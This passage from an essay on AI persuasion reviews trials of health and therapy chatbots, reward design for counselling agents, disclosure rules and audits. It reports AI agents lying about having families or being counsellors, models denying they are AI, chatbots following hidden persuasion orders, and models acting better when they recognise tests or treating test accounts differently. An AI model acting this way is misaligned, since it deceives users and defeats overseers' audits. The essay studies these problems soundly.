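The control group had only the usual local campaign, so the trial can't show whether a good leaflet would have worked as well. Sehgal, Rai and colleagues (2025), in *Brief Large Language Model–Based Chatbot Conversations and Parental Intentions for HPV Vaccination*, compared a chatbot with written material among 1,297 parents in the United States, Canada and Britain. A quarter of them read about 600 words of government health material. Half talked to GPT-4o, either in its usual style or in a chattier one with short messages, and the rest got nothing. Both the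 reading and the conversations lasted at least three minutes. GPT-4o was instructed to encourage vaccination and given each parent's main reason against it, taken from a survey a week earlier.

Parents who read the leaflets rated themselves 0.53 standard deviations more likely to vaccinate than parents who got nothing. The effect was 0.48 for GPT-4o's usual style and 0.33 for the chatty one. All three figures are larger than conventional effect sizes because the calculation removes differences that parents' earlier answers predict. After 45 days, only the leaflets still had a detectable effect, of 0.17. Neither the leaflets nor the chatbots measurably increased vaccination, though the trial was small for detecting a change in such a rare event.

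Parents in the two chatbot groups were also more likely to drop out. Of those 648 parents, 72 opened the second survey but never gave a final answer, compared with 9 of 325 in the leaflet group. If the conversation put those parents off, the chatbots were less persuasive than they seemed.

The parents' initial willingness to vaccinate may explain the different results better than how long they had access to a chatbot. Most of the Chinese parents were already willing to vaccinate, whereas parents in the later trial put their chance of doing so at 27 out of 100 on average, and a short conversation may not persuade unwilling parents. Sehgal and colleagues mention the Chinese parents' two weeks of access as one possible reason for the difference, but those parents typically used their chatbot once, for about as long as the parents in the later trial did.

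### Changing a habit

More than half of smokers know that smoking is bad for them but remain torn about quitting, so they don't need an agent to tell them about the harm. Motivational interviewing is a way of talking to people in this position. The counsellor asks open questions, restates the answers and connects the habit with what the person values, to help the person find their own reasons to change.

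Suppose a smoker says that a cigarette is the only break he gets at work. An ordinary persuader might list the dangers of smoking, while a motivational interviewer might reply that he seems to need some time to himself and ask how else he could get it. His remark is sustain talk, which favours carrying on. If he said that he would like to be able to run with his son, that would be change talk. People who produce a larger share of change talk tend to reduce risky behaviour more, according to *Use of the Dynamic Systems Development Method to Inform Technology-Assisted Motivational Interviewing*. This may be because people who are already about to change talk about it more.

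In *A Fully Generative Motivational Interviewing Counsellor Chatbot*, Ali, Mahmood and colleagues (2025) gave GPT-4o instructions for motivational interviewing with smokers and improved them with clinicians' help. Early versions wrote too much, guessed how much people smoked and brought up smoking before building any rapport. In the final version, a second copy of the model checked each message before the smoker saw it. If a message might encourage self-harm or smoking, the chatbot had to write a new one.

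The researchers tested the chatbot on 106 smokers. A week after one conversation, their average confidence that they could quit had risen from 2.8 to 4.5 out of 10, but their readiness to quit right away had not changed significantly. The study had no control group, and the researchers had mostly selected people with low confidence, whose ratings would probably have risen somewhat anyway.

GPT-4o itself rated 98% of the chatbot's remarks as consistent with motivational interviewing, compared with 92% in a collection of good human demonstrations. Its ratings agreed fairly well with those of human raters. However, the smokers gave the chatbot 42 out of 50 for empathy, while nurses in an earlier study averaged 46.

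Few randomised trials have tested such agents. *New Doc on the Block* reviewed 15 studies of AI systems that do motivational interviewing and found only three randomised trials, two of which compared motivational interviewing with a confrontational style. Veeva's *Technology Assisted Motivational Interviewing* describes a larger trial, with 440 patients over six months, that should provide better evidence. *The Role of Artificial Intelligence in Shaping the Doctor–Patient Relationship* lists a 2025 pilot trial, with only 36 patients, in which chatbot users were more physically active than the control group.

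Although motivational interviewing draws on people's own reasons, it isn't neutral. The counsellor wants to hear more arguments for change ("change talk") and fewer against it ("sustain talk"), and chooses which remarks to dwell on accordingly. This is easy to defend with a smoker who half wants to quit. With someone deciding whether to have a risky operation, it would bring out the reasons for one choice and leave the reasons against it unexplored.

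An agent can also motivate people without telling them what they need to know. *Same Question, Different Answers* (2026) cites an audit of chatbots' advice on quitting smoking in which only 14% of responses mentioned prescription medicines. A smoker could finish such a conversation eager to quit but unaware of drugs that would make it easier.

### Emotional support

The best-known trial of a therapy chatbot tested Therabot, which researchers at Dartmouth College built for therapy. In *Randomized trial of a generative AI chatbot for mental health treatment*, Heinz, Mackin and Trudeau randomly assigned 210 adults with depression, anxiety or a high risk of an eating disorder to use Therabot or go on a waiting list. Symptoms improved more with Therabot than on the waiting list, according to *Therapeutic Chatbot Shows Promise in Randomized Clinical Trial* (Psychiatric News, 2025). *Therabot Trial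 Demonstrates Promising Mental Health Benefits in First AI Therapy Study* (Landes) reports that depression symptoms fell by up to 51%. But some of that reduction would probably have happened without Therabot, since people often seek help when they feel at their worst.

A waiting list is also an easy comparison to beat, because the people on it know that they are getting no help yet. Kuta, Novak and colleagues (2026), in *Effectiveness of a Fully Automated Mobile Therapeutic Versus a General Chatbot*, also compared a therapy chatbot with ordinary ChatGPT, which is a tougher test. For three weeks, 147 adults used the therapy chatbot, talked to ChatGPT about whatever was bothering them, or did neither. On a standard questionnaire, depression fell by 0.47 standard deviations more with the therapy chatbot than in the group that used neither, and by 0.44 more with ChatGPT. Neither chatbot had a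 significant effect on anxiety, well-being or a second measure of depression. With so few people, the study could have missed a modest difference between the two chatbots, but it provides no evidence that the specialised one was better.

Other trials with active comparisons have also been disappointing. *Increasing engagement with cognitive-behavioral therapy (CBT) using generative AI* (McFadyen, Habicht and colleagues, 2026) found that people given an AI therapy app used it more over six weeks than others used digital workbooks, but didn't improve more. *AI Chatbots Fail to Lower Maternal Mental Distress* (Yesil, 2026) reports that new and expectant mothers who had a chatbot for a year were no less anxious or depressed than those without one.

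*Generative AI Fails to Prove Standalone Therapy Value* (Yesil, 2026) reports a review of 20 randomised trials that put the average effect of generative chatbots on depression at 0.21 standard deviations. Under a stricter calculation, that effect was not clearly different from zero. The effect on anxiety was smaller and not statistically significant, and 14 of the trials had a high risk of bias. *The effectiveness of AI-based cognitive behavioral therapy chatbots for anxiety and depression* found a larger effect on depression, 0.40, but almost none on anxiety. Chatbots probably help some people who would otherwise get no treatment, at least for a few weeks, but few trials have followed people for longer than three months.

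### When relief is the reward

The training method that produced the charity agent with imaginary children has also produced a counsellor. Hong and colleagues started with 1,053 typed conversations in which one person supported another through a problem such as a job crisis. The person seeking help had rated the strength of their negative emotion from 1 to 5 before and after. The reward was the fall in that rating:

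$$r = e_{\text{before}} - e_{\text{after}}$$

The researchers compared five agents in the same way as in the donation task. Fifteen people talked to each agent three times. Each person chose one problem and discussed it in every conversation, for up to 15 turns. They also rated each agent from 1 to 5 for how comforting it was and how well it helped them find solutions.

| Agent | Fall in negative emotion | Helpfulness | Comfort |
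|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 with step-by-step prompting | 1.2 | 3.4 | 2.9 |
| LLaMA copying the best human transcripts | 1.1 | 3.1 | 1.9 |
| LLaMA with reinforcement learning on imagined conversations | 1.1 | 2.7 | 3.5 |
| LLaMA copying the best hindsight conversations | 1.4 | 3.4 | 3.1 |
| LLaMA with reinforcement learning on hindsight conversations | 1.7 | 4.2 | 3.5 |

The winning agent reduced negative emotion by 1.7 points, compared with 1.4 for the next best. If all 45 conversations per agent count as independent, the standard error of this difference is

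$$\sqrt{\frac{0.9^2}{45}+\frac{0.7^2}{45}} \approx 0.17$$

so the lead of 0.3 could be due to chance. Its lead of 0.8 points in helpfulness is about four times its standard error and much more convincing. In the sample conversations, two other trained agents mostly sympathised or asked questions, while the winner suggested breathing exercises and music.

Like the charity agent, it claimed to have a family, telling a stressed worker, "What helps me is talking to friends and family." The published training material contains a more serious falsehood. In a conversation that GPT-3.5 completed, a student under pressure from their parents asks about free counsellors, and the supporter claims to be one. A frightened person might give that claim a lot of weight. As in the donation task, the reward doesn't penalise the false claim.

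The reward also doesn't depend on whether the relief is justified. Imagine 100 people who have each found a lump and rate their fear at 5. One agent tells them all that their lump is harmless, and their fear drops to 2. Another says that most lumps are harmless but that a doctor should look at this one, and their fear drops only to 4. The first agent earns a reward of 3 and the second a reward of 1.

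Asking people about their fear again some months later would help only a little. Suppose 95 of the lumps are harmless, and those people's fear falls from 5 to 1 with either agent. The other five people have cancer. With the honest agent, they are diagnosed early and their fear falls to 4. With the reassuring agent, they are diagnosed late and their fear stays at 5. The average fall is 3.85 with the honest agent and 3.80 with the reassuring one. This ranks the agents correctly, but a developer would hardly notice the difference, even though it represents five late diagnoses.

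Useful conversations can also hurt at first. In exposure therapy, people deliberately face what they fear until it frightens them less. VTDigger's *Can a chatbot be a responsible therapist?* (2026) reports that Michael Heinz, who led the Therabot trial, hopes a chatbot could guide patients through such exercises between sessions. An agent rewarded for immediate relief would learn to let patients skip them.

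### A patient refuses a statin

Fear is only one thing an agent might try to change. At least three standards apply to the result: whether the patient's health improves, whether the decision fits the patient's values, and whether the patient understands the decision. These standards can conflict, as in the following invented case.

A man of 58 has a 10% chance of a heart attack or stroke in the next ten years. A statin, a daily tablet that lowers cholesterol, would reduce this to 7.5%. Of 1,000 men like him, 25 would avoid a heart attack or stroke by taking it. He feels well, hates the idea of a daily tablet and refuses.

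One can estimate whether refusing fits his values by asking him to compare the two burdens. If a heart attack or stroke counts as 100, the expected benefit of the statin is

$$(0.10 - 0.075) \times 100 = 2.5$$

Suppose the patient thinks carefully and puts the burden of ten years of tablets at 4. Refusing the statin then fits his values, even though taking it would be better for his health. If he had put the burden at 1, taking the statin would have fit his values as well as being better for his health.

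| What happens | Better expected health | Fits his values | He understands the decision |
|---|---|---|---|
| An agent says the statin cuts his risk by a quarter, he thinks this means 25 in 100, and he accepts | Yes | No | No |
| An agent explains the figures and he refuses | No | Yes | Yes |
| An agent asks how he feels about tablets and advises against the statin without giving figures | No | Yes | No |
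| An agent explains the figures, and he accepts only to please his doctor | Yes | No | Yes |

The agent in the first row says nothing false. A developer who judged agents by the number of prescriptions would rate it above the agent in the second row, which does what informed consent requires.

When a competent adult is choosing his own treatment, the strongest candidate for the goal is a choice that fits his values, because he has to live with the tablets and the risk. Understanding the figures protects that goal, because a patient who knows them can correct an agent that is wrong about his values. Health outcomes are still the right basis for deciding which treatments to offer.

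The patient's values may not be decisive when a decision affects someone else. A parent who refuses the HPV vaccine accepts a risk on behalf of her daughter, and in China the daughter must also agree to have it. An agent has more reason to try to persuade this parent than the man in the statin example. But neither vaccine trial reports whether decisions fitted the family's values. They measured vaccination, intentions and, in China, knowledge.

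### Persuading patients for their own good

One argument for persuading patients is that leaving them alone can do harm. Cervical cancer killed about 349,000 people worldwide in 2022, according to figures that Hou and colleagues cite, yet fewer than 5% of Chinese girls aged 9 to 14 had received the HPV vaccine. Rumours and advertisements influence parents whether or not a health agent does. Many refusals are also based on false beliefs, and correcting them helps people follow their own values.

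This argument is strongest when the agent is right. SmarterArticles' *The Unproven Cure* (2026) describes a test in which doctors rated chatbots' answers to 222 questions of the kind patients ask. They judged 5% of Claude's answers and 13.5% of GPT-4o's to be unsafe. Newer models may make fewer mistakes, but more patients will act on an agent's mistakes if it is persuasive.

The objection from autonomy is that a patient may be unable to resist an influence they don't notice. Li, Liang and colleagues (2026), in *Invisible Impact of Empathy on Behavioral Change*, gave 13 people three exercise coaches that differed only in how much empathy they expressed. Over six weeks, participants struggled to tell the coaches apart, yet the more empathetic coaches were associated with a larger increase in daily steps. The study is too small to prove much, but it illustrates the concern.

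A kind nurse also affects patients in ways they don't notice. That comparison is a good defense of warmth in an exercise coach, whose users have already decided that they want to exercise, because the warmth helps them keep to a plan they chose. The defense is weaker when the patient is still deciding, because warmth can interfere with the choice by making it awkward to say no.

Patients may also come to depend on a chatbot. *The Digital Mirror* reports that chatbots appeal to people partly because they are always available and never seem to judge. Dartmouth's *First Therapy Chatbot Trial Yields Mental Health Benefits* (2025) reports that Therabot's users said they could trust it about as much as a mental health professional. Such trust could help people through treatment, or lead them to put off seeing a doctor. In the earlier study of relationship advice, some users became less comfortable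 asking friends and experts for help.

But dependence isn't inevitable. In the Chinese vaccine trial, the chatbot led more parents to consult a health professional. A chatbot should also be compared with the care a person would otherwise get, which may be none if they can't get an appointment.

Commercial interest is harder to dismiss, because a subscription app earns money when people keep using it, whether or not they get better. The trial by McFadyen and colleagues shows that more use doesn't always mean more recovery. Most of those researchers worked for Limbic, which makes the app they tested, but they still reported that it didn't improve outcomes. Ali and colleagues urge makers of for-profit therapy products to work with mental health experts and test long-term effects before release.

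A profit motive alone can't disqualify an agent, since doctors and drug companies have financial interests too. The danger depends on what the agent's owner gains from a particular answer. In China, the domestic HPV vaccines cost about $48 a dose and the imported one almost four times as much. The imported one covers more types of the virus, so an agent working for its maker could steer parents towards it using only true statements. A family with little money might be better off hearing about the cheaper vaccine first.

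### Counting a refusal as a success

An agent should ask what matters to the patient before it recommends anything. If it recommends the statin first, the man may play down his dislike of tablets to agree with it. The questions should cover both sides, such as what worries him about a stroke and what would bother him about daily treatment, because a person's answers can depend on what they have just been thinking about.

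The explanation should then give the same kind of figures for every option, including doing nothing. "75 in 1,000 instead of 100 in 1,000" is harder to misread than "a quarter less". The agent can ask him to explain the choice in his own words and correct any misunderstanding before he decides.

A healthcare agent's training reward should not depend on which option the patient chooses. Suppose 1,000 patients are considering a statin. After a clear explanation, 600 accept and 400 refuse, all in line with their values. After a frightening story about a stroke, 800 accept, including 200 who would have refused if they had understood the figures. If the reward counts acceptances, the story scores higher than the explanation, by 800 to 600. If it instead counts every decision that fits the patient's values, including informed refusals, the explanation scores higher, by 1,000 to 800.

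An agent could also inflate this score by talking patients into values that match its recommendation. Someone other than the agent should therefore ask a sample of patients about their values and test their understanding, preferably some days later. A patient who has changed their mind by then should be able to reverse the decision easily.

The agent can steer more in some cases than in others. If someone describes crushing chest pain, it should tell them to call an ambulance at once, because nearly everyone would want that and delay could kill them. It can encourage and remind a smoker who wants to quit. It should hold back most when reasonable people would choose differently, as with the statin. If the man understands the figures and still says no, the agent should record his reasons, tell him he can come back to the question, and stop trying to persuade him.

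## What do disclosure, consent and rules achieve?

A patient can ask a health agent to stop persuading him only if he knows it is trying to persuade him. Several safeguards therefore tell people that they are talking to an AI, that it is trying to change their minds, or whom it works for. Others require permission first or forbid some kinds of influence.

### Telling people that it is an AI

Since 2 August 2026, the European Union's AI Act has required chatbot makers to let people know that they are dealing with an AI. In the week before the rule took effect, Rauchfleisch and Jungherr (2026), in *Toward Meaningful Transparency for AI Chatbots*, tested whether such a notice makes people harder to persuade. They had 1,500 British adults talk to a GPT-5.6 model that argued for one of 60 policies. All participants knew that a campaign for the policy was behind the chatbot. The model had the same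 instructions every time, and only the notice on the screen differed.

| Notice | Rise in support (points out of 100) |
|---|---|
| None | 12.6 |
| Label identifying the AI | 13.1 |
| The same label, plus the chatbot's instructions | 6.3 |

The label alone made no meaningful difference, and the researchers could rule out an effect of more than 3.7 points in either direction. Nearly everyone who had the label remembered it, but they learned nothing new from it. At least 98% of people in every group knew that they had talked to an AI, and 30% of those without a label wrongly remembered seeing one.

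Labels don't seem to weaken written arguments either. In *Labeling Messages as AI-Generated Does Not Reduce Their Persuasive Effects* (2025), policy messages shifted readers' views by 9.7 percentage points on average, whether the label named an AI or a human author. Some older studies in the survey *Persuasion with Large Language Models* (2024) found that people rate a text lower when they think an AI wrote it, but a lower rating doesn't mean they resist its argument.

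Telling people that they were talking to an AI rather than an expert made no significant difference to how much it persuaded them in a study by Boissin, Costello and colleagues (2025), *Dialogues with large language models reduce conspiracy beliefs*. GPT-4o argued with 955 people, each time against a conspiracy theory or another poorly supported belief that the person held. Confidence fell by about 10 points for conspiracy theories and 5 for other beliefs. Of the people who were told to expect an expert, 45% clearly thought that their partner was human and 21% suspected an AI. A label might matter more to people who would otherwise mistake the AI for a human, but excluding those who suspected an AI didn't change the result.

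Ballot, van de Sande and colleagues (2026), in *Chatbots reduce health-related conspiracy beliefs*, found the opposite with theories about COVID-19. Belief fell by 7.1 points when people knew they were talking to an AI, and by 5.9 points more when they believed they were talking to a human. But the researchers left out 87 people, about a third of the second group, who doubted that their partner was human. If none of them had changed their minds, the average fall for the whole group would have been about 8.8 points, much closer to 7.1. A label may still matter more for health than for other subjects.

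### Asking the machine itself

A company may leave out the AI label, and people can't always recognise an AI on the phone or in a dating app, but they can still ask. In *RealityTest* (2026), the UK AI Security Institute tested how models respond when people do. It first showed 784 people from 49 countries the end of a conversation, for instance with a customer service agent, and asked what they would say next to find out whether they were talking to a human. Only 31% of the 3,152 replies were direct questions. In others, people asked whether the other speaker was married, or suggested a video call.

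The researchers then put the direct questions to 17 text models and 6 speech models playing such roles. The rate at which answers disclosed that the speaker was an AI ranged from 8% to 92% for the text models and from 10% to 57% for the speech models. It was 13% for GPT-4o and 86% for the newer GPT-5.1. In text, the wording of the question explained more of the variation (26%) than the choice of model (18%). Disclosure was less common in scenarios such as scams, where people most need to know that they are talking to an AI.

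The researchers added the line "Never say you are AI" to the instructions only for the models that had done best, and even these then admitted to being AI just 3% to 27% of the time. Claude Opus 4.6 did so nearly 90% of the time with no role to play, but less than 5% of the time with the added line. The test counted only clear admissions, so a model that failed may have dodged the question rather than lied. In *Is This a Bot?*, however, Wynne tested eight leading models, and seven falsely claimed to be human when it helped with their task, without being instructed to.

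### Telling people that it wants to persuade them

In the experiment by Rauchfleisch and Jungherr, showing people a notice with the chatbot's instructions halved the chatbot's effect. The notice revealed which side the chatbot would take, that it would use facts and evidence, and that it had been told to hide its aim. The design can't show which of these disclosures mattered most. People who saw the notice argued back more and found the conversation more manipulative, but they weren't significantly angrier. Participants had to stay for at least two exchanges, so the study can't show how many voters would have left immediately.

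People who read the instructions also thought less of the campaign's methods and favoured stronger penalties for it. Campaigns therefore have good reason not to volunteer the instructions, and a disclosure rule would need a way to check what they report.

A general warning may help even if it doesn't reveal a particular chatbot's instructions. *A light-touch AI literacy intervention helps protect against AI political persuasion* (Orchinik and Rand, 2026) reports two experiments with 3,208 Americans, some of whom were given a short text before a conversation with a chatbot. The text explained that language models can sound confident without being accurate or balanced, that someone can prompt them to persuade, and that they may emphasise one side. Participants then debated housing with GPT-4.1 or one of 15 other political questions with Grok 4.5.

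The warning reduced persuasion by 48% (95% confidence interval: 37% to 60%). Telling people which side the model would argue for made no further detectable difference. Trust in AI in general fell by less than 1 point out of 100, a drop that could be due to chance.

The 48% figure averages the percentage reductions on different topics. In points, the average reduction was only 2.1, while people without a warning moved by an average of 8.4. One can't simply divide these two numbers, because the averages weight the topics differently, but they suggest that "half" is a rough estimate. The warning may also have less effect once people have seen it many times.

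### Telling people whom it serves

A shopper may know that a chatbot is meant to sell her something without knowing which products sponsors have paid to promote. In *Commercial Persuasion in AI-Mediated Conversations*, Salvi, Cuevas and Horta Ribeiro had 2,012 people choose an e-book from a catalogue in which a randomly chosen fifth of the books were sponsored.

| How the shop promoted sponsored books | Share of people who chose one |
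|---|---|
| Near the top of ordinary search results | 22.4% |
| First in a chatbot's list, with neutral descriptions | 26.8% |
| By a chatbot with orders to promote them | 61.2% |
| By the same chatbot, with a warning and "Sponsored" labels | 55.5% |
| By a chatbot with orders to promote them without being noticed | 40.7% |

People choosing at random would have picked a sponsored book 20% of the time. The chatbot raised this to 61.2%, and the warning and labels lowered it by 5.7 percentage points, about a seventh of the increase. That reduction could be due to chance, but the study was too small to rule out a true reduction of about 12 points.

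The warning may have worked less well than in the political experiments because a shopper has no opinion to defend. A sponsored book can also be a good book, and shoppers can't tell from the label which better one the chatbot left out. When the researchers revealed which books were sponsored, the share of people in the persuasive-chatbot groups who kept their book instead of taking a dollar fell by only about 5 percentage points, and most of those who had kept a book still wanted it.

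### Warnings weaken true claims too

In *Perceived political bias in large language models reduces persuasive abilities*, DiGiuseppe and Robison instructed ChatGPT to correct economic misconceptions and remain truthful. Some of the study's 2,144 American participants first read that ChatGPT's training data favoured the party they opposed. The strongest version of this message included a picture of OpenAI's head, Sam Altman, with a politician from that party.

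People who saw this version changed their beliefs 28% less. Among those who had strongly believed the misconception, the share who completely reversed their view fell from 34% to 22%. They wrote more to the chatbot and argued with it more. A politician who calls a chatbot biased can therefore make it harder for the chatbot to correct supporters' misconceptions, whether or not the accusation is fair.

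A better safeguard would reduce persuasion toward false beliefs without reducing persuasion toward true ones. Instructing the chatbot to be accurate came closer to this in the conspiracy experiments, but users can't give that instruction to a chatbot whose owner wants it to mislead them.

### An experiment without consent

A warning gives people the chance to resist persuasion, while asking for consent lets them decline to take part. Researchers from the University of Zurich neither warned Reddit users nor asked for their consent before trying to persuade them with AI-written comments. The experiment ran from November 2024 to March 2025, according to Willison's *Unauthorized Experiment on CMV Involving AI-generated Comments*. The Decoder reports that the researchers posted 1,783 comments on r/ChangeMyView and that replies tailored to the person had the highest success rate, 18%. According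 to Notebookcheck, the AI tailored these replies using details such as age, ethnicity and political orientation, which it inferred from people's earlier posts.

The forum's rules banned AI-generated comments, and the researchers hadn't asked its moderators for permission. Besides the supposed rape victim, their invented personas included a trauma counsellor and a Black man who opposed Black Lives Matter. The researchers checked every comment before posting it. They argued that telling people would have made the study unfeasible, and that the subject was important enough to justify breaking the rules.

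The moderators made the experiment public in April 2025 and complained to the university. They also accused the researchers of switching to personalised arguments that the ethics committee had not approved. Retraction Watch's *Experiment using AI-generated posts on Reddit draws fire for ethics concerns* (2025) quotes Casey Fiesler, an information scientist, who called the experiment "one of the worst violations of research ethics I've ever seen". Sarah Gilbert of Cornell University feared that people might stop debating on the forum if they suspect they are talking to bots.

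The university's ethics committee had seen the plan a year earlier, according to Swissinfo. It warned the researchers that the study would be "exceptionally challenging" and recommended changes, but its advice was not legally binding, as the university explained in 404 Media's *Reddit issuing formal legal demands against researchers*. After the complaint, the university gave the lead researcher a formal warning. It also called the risks minimal and thought suppressing the results would be disproportionate.

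The researchers later apologised and decided not to publish. The committee promised stricter reviews. According to Research Live's *Researchers used Reddit to conduct undisclosed AI-based study*, the university will coordinate with online communities before such experiments. Reddit banned the accounts and threatened legal action.

### Could the researchers have asked first?

The researchers had a valid concern about asking for consent, because anyone who agrees to take part in a study of AI persuasion has in effect read a warning. If that warning works as well as the ones above, the measured effect could be 5 points in a study with consent, compared with 10 in a secret study.

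People can consent without learning exactly what will happen or when. Participants in the basic income experiment, for example, received only a general notice that they might see persuasive material. Researchers could estimate how much such a notice matters by reminding a random half of participants about it and comparing the two halves.

On Reddit, the researchers could have asked forum members to agree to receive some AI comments over the following months, then told them afterwards which comments were AI-written. The volunteers would have differed from other members, but they would still have been debating their own opinions in a familiar place. Such consent would hardly cover comments in which an AI claimed to be a rape victim. The moderators told Retraction Watch that they gladly help researchers who approach them first.

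The moderators also pointed to OpenAI's test, which used downloaded posts and involved no experiment on the forum's members. But such a test can't show whether the original poster would have changed their mind.

In *A Case For Ethical and Transparent Research Experiments in the Public Interest*, Gilbert, Zimmer and Matias condemn the Zurich study but defend experiments conducted openly. Consent also needs to cover what happens to the conversations. In *A Research Agenda for Studying LLM-Powered Persuasion Technology to Mitigate Misinformation*, Wardle, Brown and Scales (2026) warn that published transcripts can contain personal disclosures. They also warn that people who resist a chatbot may end up holding false beliefs more firmly.

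### What European law forbids

Besides requiring chatbots to identify themselves, the EU's AI Act bans some manipulation. The ban, in Article 5, has applied since February 2025, and companies that break it face fines of up to €35 million or 7% of their worldwide turnover, whichever is higher. It covers a practice only if all its conditions are met. The table shows how they would apply to two agents if both operated in Europe.

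| Condition | Charity agent that invents children | Assistant with hidden political orders |
|---|---|---|
| It uses subliminal, purposefully manipulative or deceptive techniques | Yes, it lies | Probably, since it hides its purpose |
| Their aim or effect is to materially distort behaviour | Arguably, if the lie matters to donors | Arguably, if it aims to change votes and not only opinions |
| They appreciably impair people's ability to make an informed decision | Arguably | Doubtful if the arguments are fair |
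| People therefore make a decision they would not otherwise have made | Only if the lie produced the gift | Hard to show for any one voter |
| This causes significant harm, or is reasonably likely to | No, for a gift of $2 | Unclear, since a changed vote may not count |

The ban does not cover the charity agent, even though it lies, because the harm is small. The same lie might break the law if it persuaded a pensioner to give away her savings. To apply the ban to the political assistant, a regulator would have to show that it changed people's decisions as well as their opinions, and explain why a vote for basic income is a harm, which supporters of the policy would dispute.

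The words "aim or effect" make the ban broader than many philosophers' definitions, which require intent. According to the Act's preamble, a company need not have intended any harm. A second ban covers systems that exploit people's age, disability, or social or economic situation, but it also requires significant harm.

The preamble also protects lawful medical treatment, such as treatment given with the patient's explicit consent, and ordinary advertising that complies with other laws. The European Commission published guidelines on the bans in February 2025, but they are not binding, and the courts have the final say on how to interpret the bans.

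The duty to identify an AI is much easier to apply, although it doesn't cover cases where this would be obvious to a reasonably observant person. If users already knew they were talking to an AI, complying wouldn't make either agent less persuasive. Rauchfleisch and Jungherr suggest borrowing from the EU's rules on political advertising, which don't cover chatbots but require advertisers to name the sponsor and explain how they used personal data to choose their audience.

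### American state laws

Several American states regulate particular uses. California's BOT Act, in force since 2019, bans using a bot while hiding that it is one in order to deceive people into buying something or to influence their vote. Nobody is liable under the Act if the bot identifies itself, so an assistant that says it is an AI can follow secret political instructions without breaking this law. A request for a donation may also fall outside the Act because nobody is selling anything.

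Newer laws deal with health and companionship. Since January 2026, California has barred AI systems from implying that they hold a health professional's licence. This ban would cover the invented counsellor in Hong and colleagues' training conversations. The state also requires companion chatbots to identify themselves where a reasonable person might think they were human. Illinois went further in 2025 and banned AI from conducting therapy by itself.

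Utah's law on mental health chatbots, also from 2025, comes closest to requiring disclosure of whom a chatbot serves. When such a chatbot recommends a product, it must identify the recommendation as an advertisement and disclose any sponsorship. The e-book experiment suggests that these disclosures may inform users without protecting them much.

The manipulation section of a Texas law in force since January 2026 bans only AI that someone intentionally designs or uses to encourage self-harm, violence or crime. It is clearer than the European ban but covers almost none of the steering in the experiments.

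### What developers promise

Anthropic's constitution for Claude, which the company published in January 2026 and uses in training, is stricter than any of these laws. It allows Claude to change minds with evidence and sound arguments, but not with techniques that "exploit psychological weaknesses or biases". If Claude would be uncomfortable disclosing how it is influencing someone, the constitution treats that as a warning sign. A company that builds a product on Claude can give it another name and personality, but can't have it deny being an AI to someone who sincerely asks.

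Experiments with Claude show that such a document doesn't guarantee compliance. In *RealityTest*, one line stopped Claude Opus 4.6 from admitting that it was an AI, although the constitution arguably permits evasive answers. The same model promoted conspiracy theories when researchers told it to, and Claude Sonnet 5 followed the hidden instruction to argue about basic income.

OpenAI's Model Spec, its public description of how its models should behave, has been based on five values since October 2026. Faithfulness to human intent comes first, and the others include "honesty and transparency" and "human agency". If a company secretly orders a model to persuade its users, these values conflict, because the company and its users intend different things. An earlier version, from 2025, barred the assistant from ever steering users in pursuit of "an agenda of its own". Read literally, that rule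 doesn't cover an agenda set by the company.

Developers also publish safety frameworks, which describe how they will handle dangerous abilities in their models. In April 2025, OpenAI removed persuasion from the risks its framework tracks. It said it would instead address persuasion through a ban on using its products for political campaigning, investigations of misuse, and the Model Spec. Google DeepMind added harmful manipulation to its framework in September 2025. Its threshold is a model that someone could misuse to "systematically and substantially change beliefs and behaviors" in high-stakes settings, causing severe harm on a large scale.

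The charity agent would fall far below the threshold in Google DeepMind's framework, so the framework provides no protection against everyday manipulation. Companies can also change these frameworks whenever they like. According to the *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026), twelve companies published or updated such frameworks in 2025, but most such efforts remain voluntary.

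### What outsiders can check

An outsider can easily see whether a chatbot carries a label, and can test whether it discloses that it is an AI by asking it in many different ways. Sponsored recommendations are also fairly easy to audit if the shop reveals which products are sponsored. The auditor can then send the same requests to the shop's chatbot and to an ordinary one, and compare how often each recommends those products.

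Hidden political orders take more work. The assistant in the basic income experiment raised the subject in about 3.4% of conversations. If an auditor held 100 similar conversations, the chance of missing it completely would be

$$(1 - 0.034)^{100} \approx 0.03$$

But an ordinary chatbot also sometimes mentions basic income. If it does so in 1% of conversations, an auditor would need about 600 conversations with each chatbot for a good chance of detecting the difference. The auditor would also have to guess which subject to check, or search the replies for any subject that comes up unusually often.

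The method works less well if a chatbot treats people differently, as the model trained by Williams and colleagues did. An auditor would find nothing if the test accounts didn't resemble the few users the model singled out. Models can also behave better when they recognise a test, and Bengio and colleagues report that models increasingly recognise tests. Records of real conversations would avoid both problems, but they are private, and usually only the company has them.

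Testing a model directly also does not reveal the instructions another company later adds to it. A regulator with the power to inspect system prompts and training rewards could find a secret instruction to promote a policy, or a reward for every vaccination booking. The regulator could also check whether a notice about the chatbot's purpose matched its real instructions.

Access wouldn't settle what counts as manipulation. The European ban, Anthropic's constitution and Google DeepMind's framework all use terms that need interpretation, such as "manipulative", "weaknesses" and "harm". In Google DeepMind's study, experts and ordinary raters disagreed about difficult cases. An auditor can show that an agent falsely claimed to have children, hid its sponsor or mentioned one policy more often than an ordinary chatbot would. Rules against those acts are easier to enforce than a rule against manipulation,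 but they don't cover a debater who misleads people by choosing which true facts to mention.
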